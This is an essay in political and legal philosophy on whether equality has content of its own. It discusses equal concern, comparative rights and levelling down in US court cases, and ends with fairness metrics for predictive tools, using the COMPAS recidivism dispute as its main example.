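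The objection shows that equal concern cannot determine whom it covers, but it still rules out some ways of treating the people it does cover. A government that owed concern only to its citizens could not count the safety of those in the capital as four times as important as the safety of those in the provinces. There is also a strong reason to include the territories, because a state controls many of the means by which the people it governs could protect themselves.

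### The two sick children

Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment from treatment as an equal. In his example, a parent has two sick children and one dose of medicine. The disease is killing one child and making the other uncomfortable. If the parent tosses a coin, the children get equal treatment in one sense, because each has the same chance of getting the medicine. But the parent has not treated them as equals, because tossing a coin means ignoring how much more one child needs the dose.

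Westen answered in his 1990 book that Dworkin had found a different rule for distributing medicine, not a second idea of equality. Someone who believes medicine should be given out by coin toss should toss coins for all children alike, and someone who believes it should be given out by need should apply the test of need to all children alike, so equality means the same thing in both cases.

Waldron calls this correct but superficial. Westen has shown that the formal principle fits either rule, which no one disputes, but the parent still has to choose one. Equal concern may give her a reason to choose need, because a coin toss gives one child's discomfort the same weight as another child's death.

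Equal concern doesn't always count against a lottery. O'Brian repeats an example from Peters in which eleven men are drowning and the lifeboat has room for ten. If the men don't differ in any relevant way, drawing lots gives each of them a 10/11 chance. Peters and O'Brian explain this without appealing to equality, since the reasons for rescuing one man apply just as much to the others. Flipping a coin is wrong in the children's case because the reasons differ in strength.

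Dworkin went further, arguing that a citizen's wealth depends heavily on which laws the government enacts, and that a government that curtails welfare must explain to poor people how it has still shown them equal concern. O'Brian answers that two people's lives can matter equally even if it is not important that the lives themselves be equal. He imagines parents with two healthy, happy sons, a lawyer earning £200,000 a year and a manager earning £40,000. If the parents leave half their money to each, few would accuse them of caring less about the manager. If the second son were paralysed and unable to work, many parents would leave him nearly everything because of his need, not because of the gap between the brothers.

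This is a good argument against deriving equal wealth from equal concern, but not against Waldron, who claims only that equal concern helps people judge rules. The parents' two wills are good examples of equal concern, because both sons' interests count equally and their shares differ when their needs differ.

### Is equal concern only consistency?

O'Brian also applies Westen's criticism to equal concern. He cites the philosopher R. M. Hare, who called the right to equal concern and respect "nothing but a restatement of the requirement that moral principles be universalisable". A person's judgment is universalisable if she is prepared to make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, so she cannot favour someone merely by name. Every plausible moral theory meets this requirement, so if equal concern amounts to no more than this, it requires only that we treat people as they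 should be treated.

The rule "citizens first" shows that the two requirements differ. It names no one, and an official could sincerely accept it for every country, including those where he would be a foreigner without a mask. The rule would then be universalisable, but it would still give less weight to non-citizens' interests than to citizens'.

O'Brian has a better case against some of Dworkin's uses of the principle. Dworkin thought it contradictory to say both that equal concern requires a policy and that liberty forbids it. O'Brian infers that Dworkin had put every relevant consideration into equal concern, so that it meant only that governments should do the best thing overall, which no one could deny. To keep its content, the principle has to be about how much weight people's interests get, and it has to leave room for other values that may conflict with it.

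### Worth, merit and common humanity

The philosopher Gregory Vlastos, from whom Waldron adapted the argument for putting the most vulnerable first, distinguished a person's worth from her merit, meaning qualities such as skill and achievement. According to Vlastos, philosophers who assert equal human worth know that people differ in merit, and they assert it to limit how far anyone may appeal to merit on fundamental questions. On this view, an engineer may earn more than a less skilled colleague, but her skill gives her no better claim to a gas mask.

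In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, Bernard Williams (2005) considers what people could be equal in if they differ in so many ways. One answer is that they are all human, which he calls a useful tautology. It reminds us that anyone who belongs to the species and speaks a language is also likely to feel pain and affection and to suffer when she loses what she loves. Some societies attend to these capacities in one group and neglect them in another.

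A defender of such a society might reply that he knows the other group feels pain, but that his moral principles give that pain no weight because the group's members are black. Williams denies that this is a moral principle and compares it to the whim of a ruler who executes everyone whose name contains three Rs. He notes that people who discriminate by colour rarely give colour alone as their reason. They claim that colour goes with stupidity or irresponsibility, which might at least be relevant if the claim were true. The Nazis' anthropologists invented theories to supply reasons of this kind.

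Williams challenges Westen's claim that people become morally alike only when someone adopts a standard. He rejects the assumption that calling a feature relevant always commits the speaker to a particular moral outlook. Westen could answer that "colour alone is no reason" is itself a standard, though one that nearly everyone accepts. That answer preserves his thesis about where norms come from, but not the idea that anyone can decide as they please what counts as alike in "treat likes alike".

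For Williams, respecting people means trying to see their lives as they see them, as well as noticing their pain. From a technical point of view, a man who spends his life on a machine that could never work is only a failed inventor, but from a human point of view he is a man who wanted to succeed as an inventor, and other people owe him some effort to see his life that way. This bears on equality because titles such as "failed inventor" or "junior executive" mark people's places in a hierarchy, and respect means looking past those titles. Williams concedes that the notion is vague. He also sees that it needs a further rule against destroying people's sense of their own purposes, since the most degraded people may have come to see themselves as their exploiters do.

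### Is "equal" redundant?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1978 that a right to equal concern and respect is just a right to concern and respect. Dworkin added "equal" to show that no one has a greater right than anyone else, but this already follows if everyone in the group has the same claim to the right. Westen repeated the argument in a footnote. Raz's argument is a stronger objection to Waldron than the point about coins, because it applies to the deep principle itself.

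Frankfurt (1997), in *Equality and Respect*, supports the objection more fully. He thinks each person is entitled to respect and concern because of what he is and what he has done, and that this has nothing essential to do with what others receive. If all human beings have the same entitlements, they have them because they share the relevant features, such as the capacity to suffer. Impartiality requires the same response to the same features, so the equality is a by-product. Westen analyzes the burglars' sentences in the same way.

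Replacing equal rights with plain rights, as Westen does, works well for respect. An official who refuses to listen to an applicant wrongs her even if he refuses to listen to everyone. Concern is different when there is not enough of something to go round. Suppose a minister holds that everyone has a right to concern, but counts a citizen's interests five times as much as a non-citizen's. She denies concern to no one, and she would give a mask to a non-citizen if no citizen wanted it. But if the mask would do four times as much good for a non-citizen without a sealed room as for a citizen with one, she will still give it to the citizen. Her policy is compatible with a right to concern but not with a right to equal concern.

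Raz could reply that the minister has misunderstood the right, because it is a right to the concern due to any human being as such, and non-citizens are as human as citizens. This reply rules out her policy without using the word "equal". So does Jeremy Bentham's dictum "Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", which O'Brian quotes. But "one" has meaning here only in relation to what others count for. If the minister doubled the weight of everyone's interests, she would distribute the masks exactly as before, because only the ratio matters. A claim to equal weight is therefore comparative, like the claim of the voter in the large constituency, and Frankfurt is wrong to treat it as a set of separate entitlements.

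### Doctrines that ranked human beings

Waldron doesn't doubt that Raz and Westen can restate the principle without the word "equality", but he can't see why they would want to. He thinks the word fits because the principle developed in opposition to doctrines that ranked human beings. His example is the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who wrote in 1907 that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and black people would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could have a higher life. Rashdall meant this seriously, and he accepted that the principle of equal consideration alone could not justify it.

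That admission is strong evidence that the principle has content, because the man who made it was prepared to override the principle and knew what it ruled out. He counted the people he would sacrifice as human beings but ranked them lower, so reminding him that they were human would not have refuted him. He also differs from the bigot Williams describes, because he appealed to a value, a higher form of life, and not to colour alone.

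The principle of equal human worth has a shorter and more disputed history than "treat like cases alike". Huq (2020) notes in *Equality's Understudies* that claims to equal entitlements based on common humanity began to guide political action only in the eighteenth century. People fought over those claims, which they would not have done if the claims had ruled nothing out.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

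A dispute is verbal if the parties agree about every case and differ only in how they describe it. By this test, much of the disagreement between Waldron and Raz is verbal. According to a British Academy memoir, Raz rejected equality as a basis for political philosophy and defended moral worth, respect and well-being instead, yet his liberal positions were somewhat more radically progressive than Dworkin's. Waldron and Raz would both have condemned Rashdall. Westen could also accept equal concern in full and call it a right, as he did with other substantive principles.

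Dworkin and O'Brian's disagreement over welfare is substantive rather than verbal, because they would want governments to pass different laws. Each also disagrees substantively with anyone who gives people's interests unequal weight.

In *Practical Equality* (2019), the law professor Robert Tsai proposed that when arguments from equality divide people, lawyers and campaigners should appeal instead to fair procedure, minimal rationality, freedom from cruelty or free speech. Huq objects that the failures of sympathy that defeat claims of equality would defeat these claims too. The gas mask example suggests another difficulty. A government that gave masks to citizens first could follow a fair procedure and have a rational aim, without interfering with anyone's speech. Its critics might call the policy cruel, but they would have to explain why it was crueller than leaving some citizens without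 masks, which any rule would do in a shortage. Their explanation would be that the government had given non-citizens' safety less weight than citizens'.

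## Whether being treated worse than others is a wrong in itself

A woman who complains that an official treated her worse than her neighbour may want something the official owed her anyway, and mention the neighbour only to prove that it was available. Or she may object to the difference itself. One test is whether she would still have a complaint if the neighbour lost the benefit too. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, or making the better-off worse off to achieve equality while no one gains. If levelling down would fully answer her complaint, she was not claiming a right to the benefit. That would be a problem for Westen, who holds that claims of equality reduce to simpler claims of right.

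### Taking a benefit from everyone

Suppose the terms of the Rhodes scholarships promise every scholar a grant, and the trustees pay no one. *What Are Reasonable Limits to Equality Rights?*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, takes the view that such treatment is formally equal, though bad, and denies for that reason that anyone has a right to formal equality. Westen disagrees with this description, as he did about the robbers who all get four years instead of three, because the trustees have not treated the scholars equally under the rule that promised each of them a grant.

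If trustees pay a £10,000 grant to nine scholars out of ten, the tenth is £10,000 short. If they then take the money back from the other nine, everyone has received the same, but the tenth scholar is still £10,000 short and the other nine now have the same complaint.

Frankena imagined a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, and described him as unjust but not unequal. Westen's definitions imply that the ruler did not treat his subjects equally either, because the correct rule forbids boiling any of them. Frankena's description is closer to ordinary speech, but on both accounts the subjects' complaint is just as strong whether or not the ruler joins them.

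The victims in both examples had a claim before anyone compared them with others. The scholars had been promised something, and the subjects had a right not to be killed. Levelling down cannot satisfy a right that people already have, but this doesn't settle whether someone without such a right can complain because others fared better.

### Rights that depend on what others have

The American law professor Kenneth Simons argued in *Equality as a Comparative Right* (1985) that people can have a complaint simply because they were treated worse than others. Simons (2016), in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*, gives the example of a judge who may choose any sentence between five and ten years. A and B took part in the same crime and are alike in every relevant respect, but the judge gives A five years and B ten. The law does not entitle B to a five-year sentence, but he can complain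 that the judge treated him unjustly compared with A. The judge could correct this by giving both men the same sentence, anywhere from five to ten years. C, by contrast, is legally entitled to a five-year sentence, and the judge gives him seven. Only a five-year sentence would correct that, and giving everyone else seven years would not help.

Raz gave a general formula for rights like B's in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A strictly egalitarian principle, in his sense, has this form: all Fs who do not have G have a right to G if some Fs have G. An F has this right only because other Fs have G, so people can comply with the principle either by giving G to those who lack it or by taking it from those who have it. Suppose F stands for "Rhodes scholar" and G for "grant". If the trustees pay no one, ten scholars have a complaint under the rule that promised the grants, but none has a complaint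 under Raz's formula.

Raz did not recommend such principles, partly because they can require waste. If 100 of 1,000 people were given gas masks, the other 900 would have a right to masks that nobody could supply, so the only way to comply would be to leave all the masks in the warehouse. He also thought that people who object to inequality usually care about something else, such as the hunger of the hungry. Comparing the hungry with their neighbours matters because it shows that their hunger is greater and their claim to help more urgent. That explanation fits hunger but not the case of B, whose ten-year sentence may be no more than his crime deserves. B objects that the same judge gave A half that sentence for the same crime.

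Simons warns that whether a right is comparative does not always determine the remedy. If C deserves anything from three to five years, any sentence in that range respects his right, even though the right does not depend on anyone else's sentence. A comparative right may allow only one remedy. The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 forbids employers to correct unequal pay by cutting anyone's wages, so a firm that unlawfully pays a man $30 an hour and a woman $24 for the same work must raise her pay to $30. But if it had paid them both $24 from the start, she would have had no claim to $30 under the Act. Her right depends on his wage even though the law rules out levelling down, so a ban on levelling down does not prove that a claim is noncomparative.

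### The closed swimming pools

American courts have had to decide several times whether a government can satisfy a right to equality by taking something away from everyone. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson to close its public pools. The city said it could not run integrated pools safely and economically. Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, points out that the city did not close its golf courses. He thinks a racist fear of black and white people sharing the water explains the difference.

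Peters uses the case against Simons. If the right against racial discrimination were comparative, he argues, the closure would have satisfied it, since white residents no longer had anything that black residents lacked. Yet many people think the city was still doing something wrong. Peters explains this by counting the reasons for a decision as part of the treatment. An employer who rejects one applicant for lack of qualifications and another because he is black has treated them differently, though neither gets the job. Likewise, a city that closes its pools because of race is still treating its black residents according to race.

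Simons replies, much as Westen did, that the closure distributed swimming equally but respect unequally. Peters then imagines that the council decided in secret and gave the public a completely convincing neutral explanation. Nobody would feel stigmatised, but the decision would still be unjust.

Peters is right that the wrong does not depend on how anyone feels, but Simons's own definition gives him a better answer. He defines a comparative injustice as one that depends on how others have been or *would have been* treated. The city would presumably have kept the pools open if all its residents had been white, so it treated its black residents worse than it would have treated white people in their place. The same answer covers another of Peters's examples, in which an employer rejects the only applicant for a job because he is black. No one else gets the job, but the employer would have hired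 a white man with the same qualifications.

Simons imagines a tax authority that makes black taxpayers file on 1 April and white taxpayers on 15 April, and swaps the dates every year. Over two years neither group is worse off. Simons finds the policy troubling because of the history of racial categories in America, and he still counts the objection as comparative. He was criticising Hellman's distinction between two concepts of discrimination. She replied in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that discrimination can also be an independent wrong, which does not depend on how anyone else fares. Her account fits the tax example more easily, because neither group is treated worse than the other.

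The residents claimed that race should not decide whether they had a municipal pool, not that they had a right to one. So they would have had no complaint of discrimination if the city had closed the pools because it had run out of money. But the city could not satisfy their claim by closing the pools to everyone out of prejudice.

### A lawsuit that could not win any money

*Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) is better evidence that a claim to equality can be separate from a claim to the benefit. Congress had decided to reduce spousal Social Security benefits for people with government pensions of their own. It temporarily exempted women, and men who depended on their wives for at least half their support. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, did not depend on his wife, so he lost the benefit that a woman in his position would have kept.

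Congress had also provided that if a court struck down the exception, nobody should have it. Mathews would therefore have received no more money if he won, and the government argued that he had no standing to sue. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that his right was to equal treatment, which a court can secure either by extending a benefit to the excluded group or by withdrawing it from the favoured one. It then ruled against him and left the exception in place, because the exception protected people who had planned their retirement under the old rules.

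If Mathews's claim to equal treatment had been only a claim to the money, the Court would have had to dismiss his case because of Congress's instruction. The decision does not prove that the law was right to recognise his claim, but it shows that lawyers can distinguish a claim to equal treatment from a claim to the benefit and use that distinction in practice.

### A citizenship rule for mothers and fathers

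In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Supreme Court ended unequal treatment of mothers and fathers by taking away the mothers' advantage. The law governed how unmarried American parents could pass citizenship to a child born abroad with a foreign parent. A father had to have lived in the United States for ten years, and a mother for only one. Luis Ramón Morales-Santana's father missed the requirement by twenty days. The son, who faced deportation to the Dominican Republic, argued that the rule discriminated by sex.

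Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, agreed, because the difference rested on overbroad generalisations about men and women. The Court could either give fathers the one-year rule or subject mothers to the longer one. According to FindLaw, courts ordinarily extend the benefit, but the choice depends on what the legislature would have wanted. The one-year rule was an exception for unmarried mothers, and the longer requirement was the general rule, which also applied to married couples with one foreign spouse. Extending the exception to unmarried fathers would have left children of married couples worse off than children of unmarried ones, so the Court ended the exception. By then Congress had shortened the general requirement to five years, and Justia's *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) records that the Court applied that requirement to unmarried mothers for the future,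 until Congress chose a uniform rule.

Morales-Santana won the argument about equality but gained nothing from it. Huq reports that one law professor called this the "mean remedy". Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the Court did not need to decide whether the old law was constitutional, because Morales-Santana could not obtain relief either way.

The case supports Simons, because the majority treated the right to equal treatment as real even though it did not bring citizenship with it. It also gives Westen's followers an argument. The right ruled out different requirements for mothers and fathers, but it did not determine whether the requirement should be one year or five, so the Court relied on its view of what Congress intended. The right also did not determine which parents to compare. Treating unmarried fathers like unmarried mothers would have meant treating them better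 than married fathers.

It is sometimes unclear whether a remedy levels up or down. Huq imagines a law that gives men apples and women pears. If a court let everyone choose their fruit, nobody could say whether it had levelled up or down without first deciding which fruit is better. He also mentions an Alabama law that required only husbands to pay alimony. Making wives liable too would burden the women who pay and benefit the men who receive it.

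### When someone else benefits from a mistake

In the citizenship case, the law deliberately gave mothers their advantage. Suppose instead that a tax office mistakenly pays A a $500 refund, and B, who is in the same position, asks for one too. The law entitles neither of them to a refund.

B might argue that one person's treatment is in itself a reason to treat another the same way, a principle Peters later tested with Emily and Andy's cake. In his 1997 article, Peters argued that this principle has no normative force. If the law had entitled A to the refund, it would entitle B to one as well, and B would not need the principle. If A's refund was a mistake, the principle is a reason to repeat the mistake. It therefore makes a difference only when it opposes what B is due. Peters concluded that anyone who accepts both this principle and some independent standard of justice has an incoherent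 moral system.

He also found a contradiction in the principle. If the office paid A by mistake but refused C, who is in the same position, it cannot treat B the same way as both of them.

Greenawalt answered that the principle can reinforce other reasons for a decision or conflict with them, and does not have to override them. B's claim to match A may therefore be a real reason even if the law on refunds outweighs it. Thomsen gives a similar answer to the charge of incoherence in *Concept, Principle, and Norm*. He points out that anyone who wants to benefit more than one person will face conflicts between reasons, and that these do not make a moral system incoherent if it can weigh the reasons against one another. Peters himself accepts that a believer in the principle need not let it override every other reason, which weakens his argument from conflict.

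Thomsen also removes the contradiction between A and C. He makes the strength of the reason depend on the proportion of like cases that officials have treated each way. If the office has paid nine people in B's position and refused one, it has a strong reason to pay B, and if it has paid five and refused five, the reasons cancel out. This also avoids an absurd result when 10,000 people are in the same position. Matching A's refund for all of them would cost about $5 million, but one payment in 10,000 is almost no reason to make the others.

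Following Greenawalt, Thomsen asks whether future cases should count too. Suppose a court has given seven similar offenders one sentence and five another, and both sentences are equally just. The court knows that the next fifty offenders will get the same sentence as the five. If only past cases count, the court should give the current offender the same sentence as the seven, although the other sentence would match more cases overall.

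These changes make the principle coherent but do not show that it is true. Greenawalt argues that people, at least in Western culture, feel deeply that they should not be treated worse than someone they see as an equal, and that good officials will give some weight to this feeling. He limits this to cases where the people have some significant connection and the one treated worse will know. Peters objects that this is an argument from consequences, and that officials who give in to the feeling encourage a mistaken moral belief. Greenawalt replies that the feeling is a sense of injustice, and Peters accepts this as a description of what people feel.

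Greenawalt's limits make his argument sensible advice for officials, but they count against the idea that the difference in treatment is wrong in itself. His argument implies that if the second of his burglar twins never learned that the first got probation, there would be no reason to match their sentences. If the difference itself were wrong, it would be wrong whether or not he found out.

The refund also shows that a complaint about a mistake can be comparative. The office could ask A to return the $500, and if that would satisfy B, his complaint was about the difference between them. If it is too late to recover the money, the only way to remove that difference is to pay B money the law does not entitle him to, and his claim is much harder to defend.

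### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit used levelling down to criticise the view that inequality is bad in itself. If some people are blind and others can see, blinding those who can see would remove the inequality without helping anyone. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems to have to say that this would make things better in one respect, but many people think it would not be better in any respect. The objection arises because equality is comparative. Weber points out in *Should Desert Replace Equality?* that two people with the same income are fully equal whether they are both rich or both poor.

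An egalitarian can answer that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect, equality, but far worse overall. Parfit allowed for a moderate egalitarian who always thinks the loss of well-being matters more than the gain in equality. But then her concern for equality never affects what she should do when levelling down is the only way to make people equal.

Parfit distinguished the telic view, that inequality makes a state of affairs worse, from the deontic view, that inequality is unjust because of how it came about. His objection is aimed mainly at the telic view. Nobody wronged the blind by giving other people sight, but in the legal cases there is someone to blame, such as the judge who sentenced B to twice as long as A. B can object to what the judge did without believing that the world improves whenever A's term gets longer. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues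 that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism do not fit neatly into either category, and that people have misunderstood the objection.

Thomsen adapts the objection to the courts. He asks whether there is any reason to give someone a worse decision than he should get just because courts have more often given that worse decision to people like him. He thinks there is none, which would make the principle false rather than empty. The legal philosopher Alfonso Ruiz Miguel offered a case on the other side. An office is supposed to issue certificates the next day, but its clerks usually issue them in five minutes. When one applicant argues fiercely with a clerk, the clerk tells him to come back tomorrow. The clerk has followed the rule, but Ruiz Miguel thinks he has acted unjustly, and Thomsen shares the feeling that something is wrong.

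The clerk seems to be punishing the man for arguing, and that may be the only thing wrong. If the clerk had instead followed the rule for this one applicant out of tiredness, the man would be annoyed, but it is less clear that he could call it an injustice, especially if everyone after him also had to wait.

Huq defends some levelling down by courts, arguing that it can follow from certain theories of constitutional equality even when equality conflicts with no other value. One theory aims to stop the law from dividing society into hostile groups, and another aims to stop it from subordinating one group to another. These theories are most convincing when the benefit is mainly a mark of rank. If a city reserved the front row at its parades for white residents, it could end the insult by abolishing reserved seats, and nobody would lose anything worth keeping. Citizenship is valuable for other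 reasons, so the argument is harder to make for Morales-Santana.

### Burdens that majorities do not share

Another argument for making people share burdens is practical. Guido Calabresi, a senior federal judge and former dean of Yale Law School, applies it in *The Proper Role of Equality in Constitutional Adjudication* (2025) to rights that many Americans consider fundamental but the Constitution does not list, such as the right to control one's body. He thinks courts have been wrong to protect these rights either almost absolutely or not at all. He proposes that a majority may restrict such a right if it takes on a comparable burden itself, and that courts should intervene only if the right is fundamental, the burden is severe, and it falls on people with whom the majority does not identify.

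Calabresi credits the idea to Justices Robert Jackson and Antonin Scalia and the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely. His model is the rule that a government may take private property for public use only if it pays compensation. Suppose a city of 100,000 people wants to turn a $400,000 house into a small park that is worth $3 to each resident, or $300,000 in total. If the city could take the house for nothing, most residents would vote for the park. If it has to pay the owner, each resident's share is $4, and they will probably vote against it. They would still want the park if it were worth $5 to each of them. Calabresi calls the burden that the majority accepts a "show of earnest". It proves that the majority really thinks its goal is worth the cost, and it can keep the people who bear the original burden from feeling unjustly treated.

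This argument gives a reason for equal burdens other than envy. Peters can accept it too, because it depends on the consequences of sharing burdens. It also explains why a court might strike down a restriction on a few people but uphold the same restriction on everyone. That would make little sense if the few had a noncomparative right to be free of the restriction.

But Frankena's ruler proves his sincerity as fully as anyone could by sharing the harm he imposes, and his subjects still have a complaint. Calabresi avoids concluding that such a ruler does nothing wrong because he thinks some rights, such as freedom of speech and religion, deserve protection even if everyone would share the loss. Asking whether everyone shares a loss cannot identify those rights.

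Calabresi's proposal also requires a way of comparing burdens. A ban on sleeping in parks applies to everyone but does not burden people with homes, and he includes campaigns against homeless encampments among his examples of majorities pursuing a good at someone else's expense. Applying the same rule to everyone is therefore not enough. The majority may have to bear a different burden that is similar in kind and degree, though he is suspicious of a substitute if the majority could have borne the same burden. He mentions the American Civil War draft laws, which allowed men with money to buy their way out of the army. Judging whether paying more tax is similar enough to losing a home or a night's sleep requires a view about what matters in people's lives, which no principle of equality provides.

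### What a follower of Westen can still say

A follower of Westen can accept nearly all of this. Under Westen's broad definition of rights, Mathews's claim is a right to receive whatever the favoured group receives. Someone had to decide to compare husbands with wives, and that a pension rule should not distinguish between them. Raz's formula also has no effect until someone specifies F and G. On this view, Simons has described a type of substantive rule, and the formal principle that likes should be treated alike remains empty.

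This reply shows that the norm comes from somewhere else, but it does not save the claim that statements of equality can be reduced to simpler statements of right. Although C's complaint can be reduced to the statement that the law gives him five years, B's cannot be reduced in this way, because any accurate statement of it has to mention A's sentence.

The strongest point left to Westen's follower is that a difference in treatment never seems to be enough to make an act wrong. The passer-by with one coin arguably wrongs neither beggar, and the judge wrongs B only because of the duties of his office. But those duties entitle B to a sentence that matches A's, not to five years in particular. The wrong B suffers is therefore the difference between the two sentences, even though his claim depends on the judge's duties.

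## How fairness metrics leave open the question of who is alike

B compared himself with one other man, whom the same judge had treated better. People who complain about decisions made with software usually compare groups, and computer scientists have tried to turn these complaints into fairness metrics. The metrics define fairness as an equality, so they raise Westen's question of who counts as alike, and by what standard.

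### A condition, a result and a set of groups

A predictive tool estimates something unknown about a person from records of other people. A bank, for example, may have files on thousands of past borrowers that list their incomes, debts and whether they repaid. A programmer can use the files to find a formula that separates those who repaid from those who did not, and the bank can apply it to new applicants. Some tools give a score, such as a 30 per cent chance of default. If the bank wants a yes or a no, it has to choose a cutoff, and the tool flags every applicant above it.

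A fairness metric compares a tool's results across groups. Most group metrics fit one sentence with blanks in it: among people who meet condition C, the share with result R is the same in each group. In symbols,

P(R | C, group 1) = P(R | C, group 2),

where the left side means the share with result R among members of group 1 who meet condition C. The best-known metrics fill in the blanks differently.

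| Metric | Condition C | Result R |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | none | the tool flags them |
| Equal false positive rates | they turn out not to have the outcome | the tool flags them |
| Equal false negative rates | they turn out to have the outcome | the tool does not flag them |
| Predictive parity | the tool flags them | they turn out to have the outcome |
| Calibration | the tool gives them a certain score | they turn out to have the outcome |

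A tool satisfies equalized odds if it meets both the second and the third condition. The condition picks out the people who count as alike, and the result is what they should have in common. In the last two rows, the result is a fact about people's later lives rather than a treatment, so these metrics require a flag or a score to be equally good evidence about members of each group.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) apply Westen's argument to fairness metrics in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, under the heading "The problem of emptiness". They think that anyone who chooses a metric takes a position on what can justify a difference between groups. An employer who adopts demographic parity for job interviews assumes that candidates' recorded suitability does not justify interviewing groups at different rates, perhaps because the records are biased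 or shaped by past injustice, while an employer who adopts equalized odds accepts the records as a justification.

Adding a condition to a fairness metric can change whether the same decisions satisfy it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two programmes. One admits 20 per cent of both men and women, and the other admits 60 per cent of both. If 80 of the women and 20 of the men choose the more selective programme, the university admits 28 women and 52 men. It fails demographic parity but satisfies a version that compares men and women within each programme. Whether the choice of programme excuses the gap depends on why so many women chose the more selective one, and on whether the university should take those reasons into account.

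Even the phrase "equal treatment" is too ambiguous to settle which metric to use. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), some writers use it to mean ignoring group membership, while technical work has often translated it into demographic parity. The university in the example ignores sex but fails demographic parity, so it meets the first definition and not the second.

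### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute about fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, none of which asks about race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) argued that the tool was biased against black people. Its reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

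The reporters treated every score above 4 as a flag. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* are as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

The 805 black and 349 white defendants in the second row, whom the tool wrongly flagged, have the clearest complaint. A fair comparison of the two numbers requires dividing each by the size of some larger class, and there are at least three classes to choose from.

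| Wrongly flagged defendants as a share of | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| everyone in the group | 22% | 14% |
| those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| those whom the tool flagged | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica relied on the middle row, which shows the false positive rate in its standard sense. This is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool flagged, and it was almost twice as high for black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, preferred the bottom row, in which the groups are close and white defendants do slightly worse. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that the reporters had ignored the groups' different base rates (the shares who reoffend) and insisted that the tool was equally accurate for both.

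Hellman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), points out that the principle of treating like cases alike supports both sides. Each side has its own standard of likeness. ProPublica can say that people who behaved alike after their arrest should have had the same chance of being flagged, and Northpointe can say that people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate. The dispute is confusing partly because similar words describe different fractions. The encyclopedia defines the false positive rate as a share of the people the tool flags, which is the bottom row, although its account of the dispute depends on the middle row.

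Both sides also compared black and white defendants without arguing about that choice, but ProPublica found a larger gap between men and women in what a score meant. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 per cent reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of the men, so a high score was weaker evidence that a woman would reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. The philosopher Hu argues, in work that the encyclopedia discusses, that a score cannot mean the same thing for every possible group unless the tool is perfectly accurate, so any choice of groups can be challenged in this way.

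The reporters also chose how to define the outcome, counting a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking and leaving out traffic tickets. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, two people who behave alike can differ in the outcome the tool predicts.

Someone also has to decide how close two rates must be to count as equal. The precision of COMPAS, meaning the share of flagged people who reoffended, was 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones, and most commentators call that parity. Weerts and colleagues mention an employment case in which 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a requirement, and the Court of Justice of the European Union thought the women's share did not appear to be considerably smaller. Waldron's laboratory balance and grocer's scale likewise differ in how close two weights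 must be to count as equal.

### A worked example

An example with smaller numbers shows why the two sides could not both have what they wanted. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in B, 16 of them correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
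| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Share flagged | 50 of 100 = 50% | 20 of 100 = 20% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, so the tool fails equalized odds. It also fails demographic parity.

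Suppose the makers equalise the false positive rates by raising B's to 20 per cent. The tool then wrongly flags 16 people in B instead of 4, and only half of its 32 flags in B are correct, so it no longer satisfies predictive parity. The makers could not restore parity by catching more of B's reoffenders, because 80 per cent precision with 16 wrong flags would require 64 correct ones, and only 20 people in B will reoffend.

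This change would also be levelling down, because 12 more people in B would be wrongly flagged and nobody in A would gain. Weerts and colleagues note that some programs for correcting unfairness take benefits from the better-off group. They contrast this with the Court of Justice's approach, which gives the disadvantaged group what the favoured group has until someone restores equal treatment in another way.

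The makers could instead lower A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and keep the precision at 80 per cent, but the tool would then miss 80 per cent of A's reoffenders. They can equalise any two of the three rates (precision, false positives and missed reoffenders) across the groups if they let the third differ.

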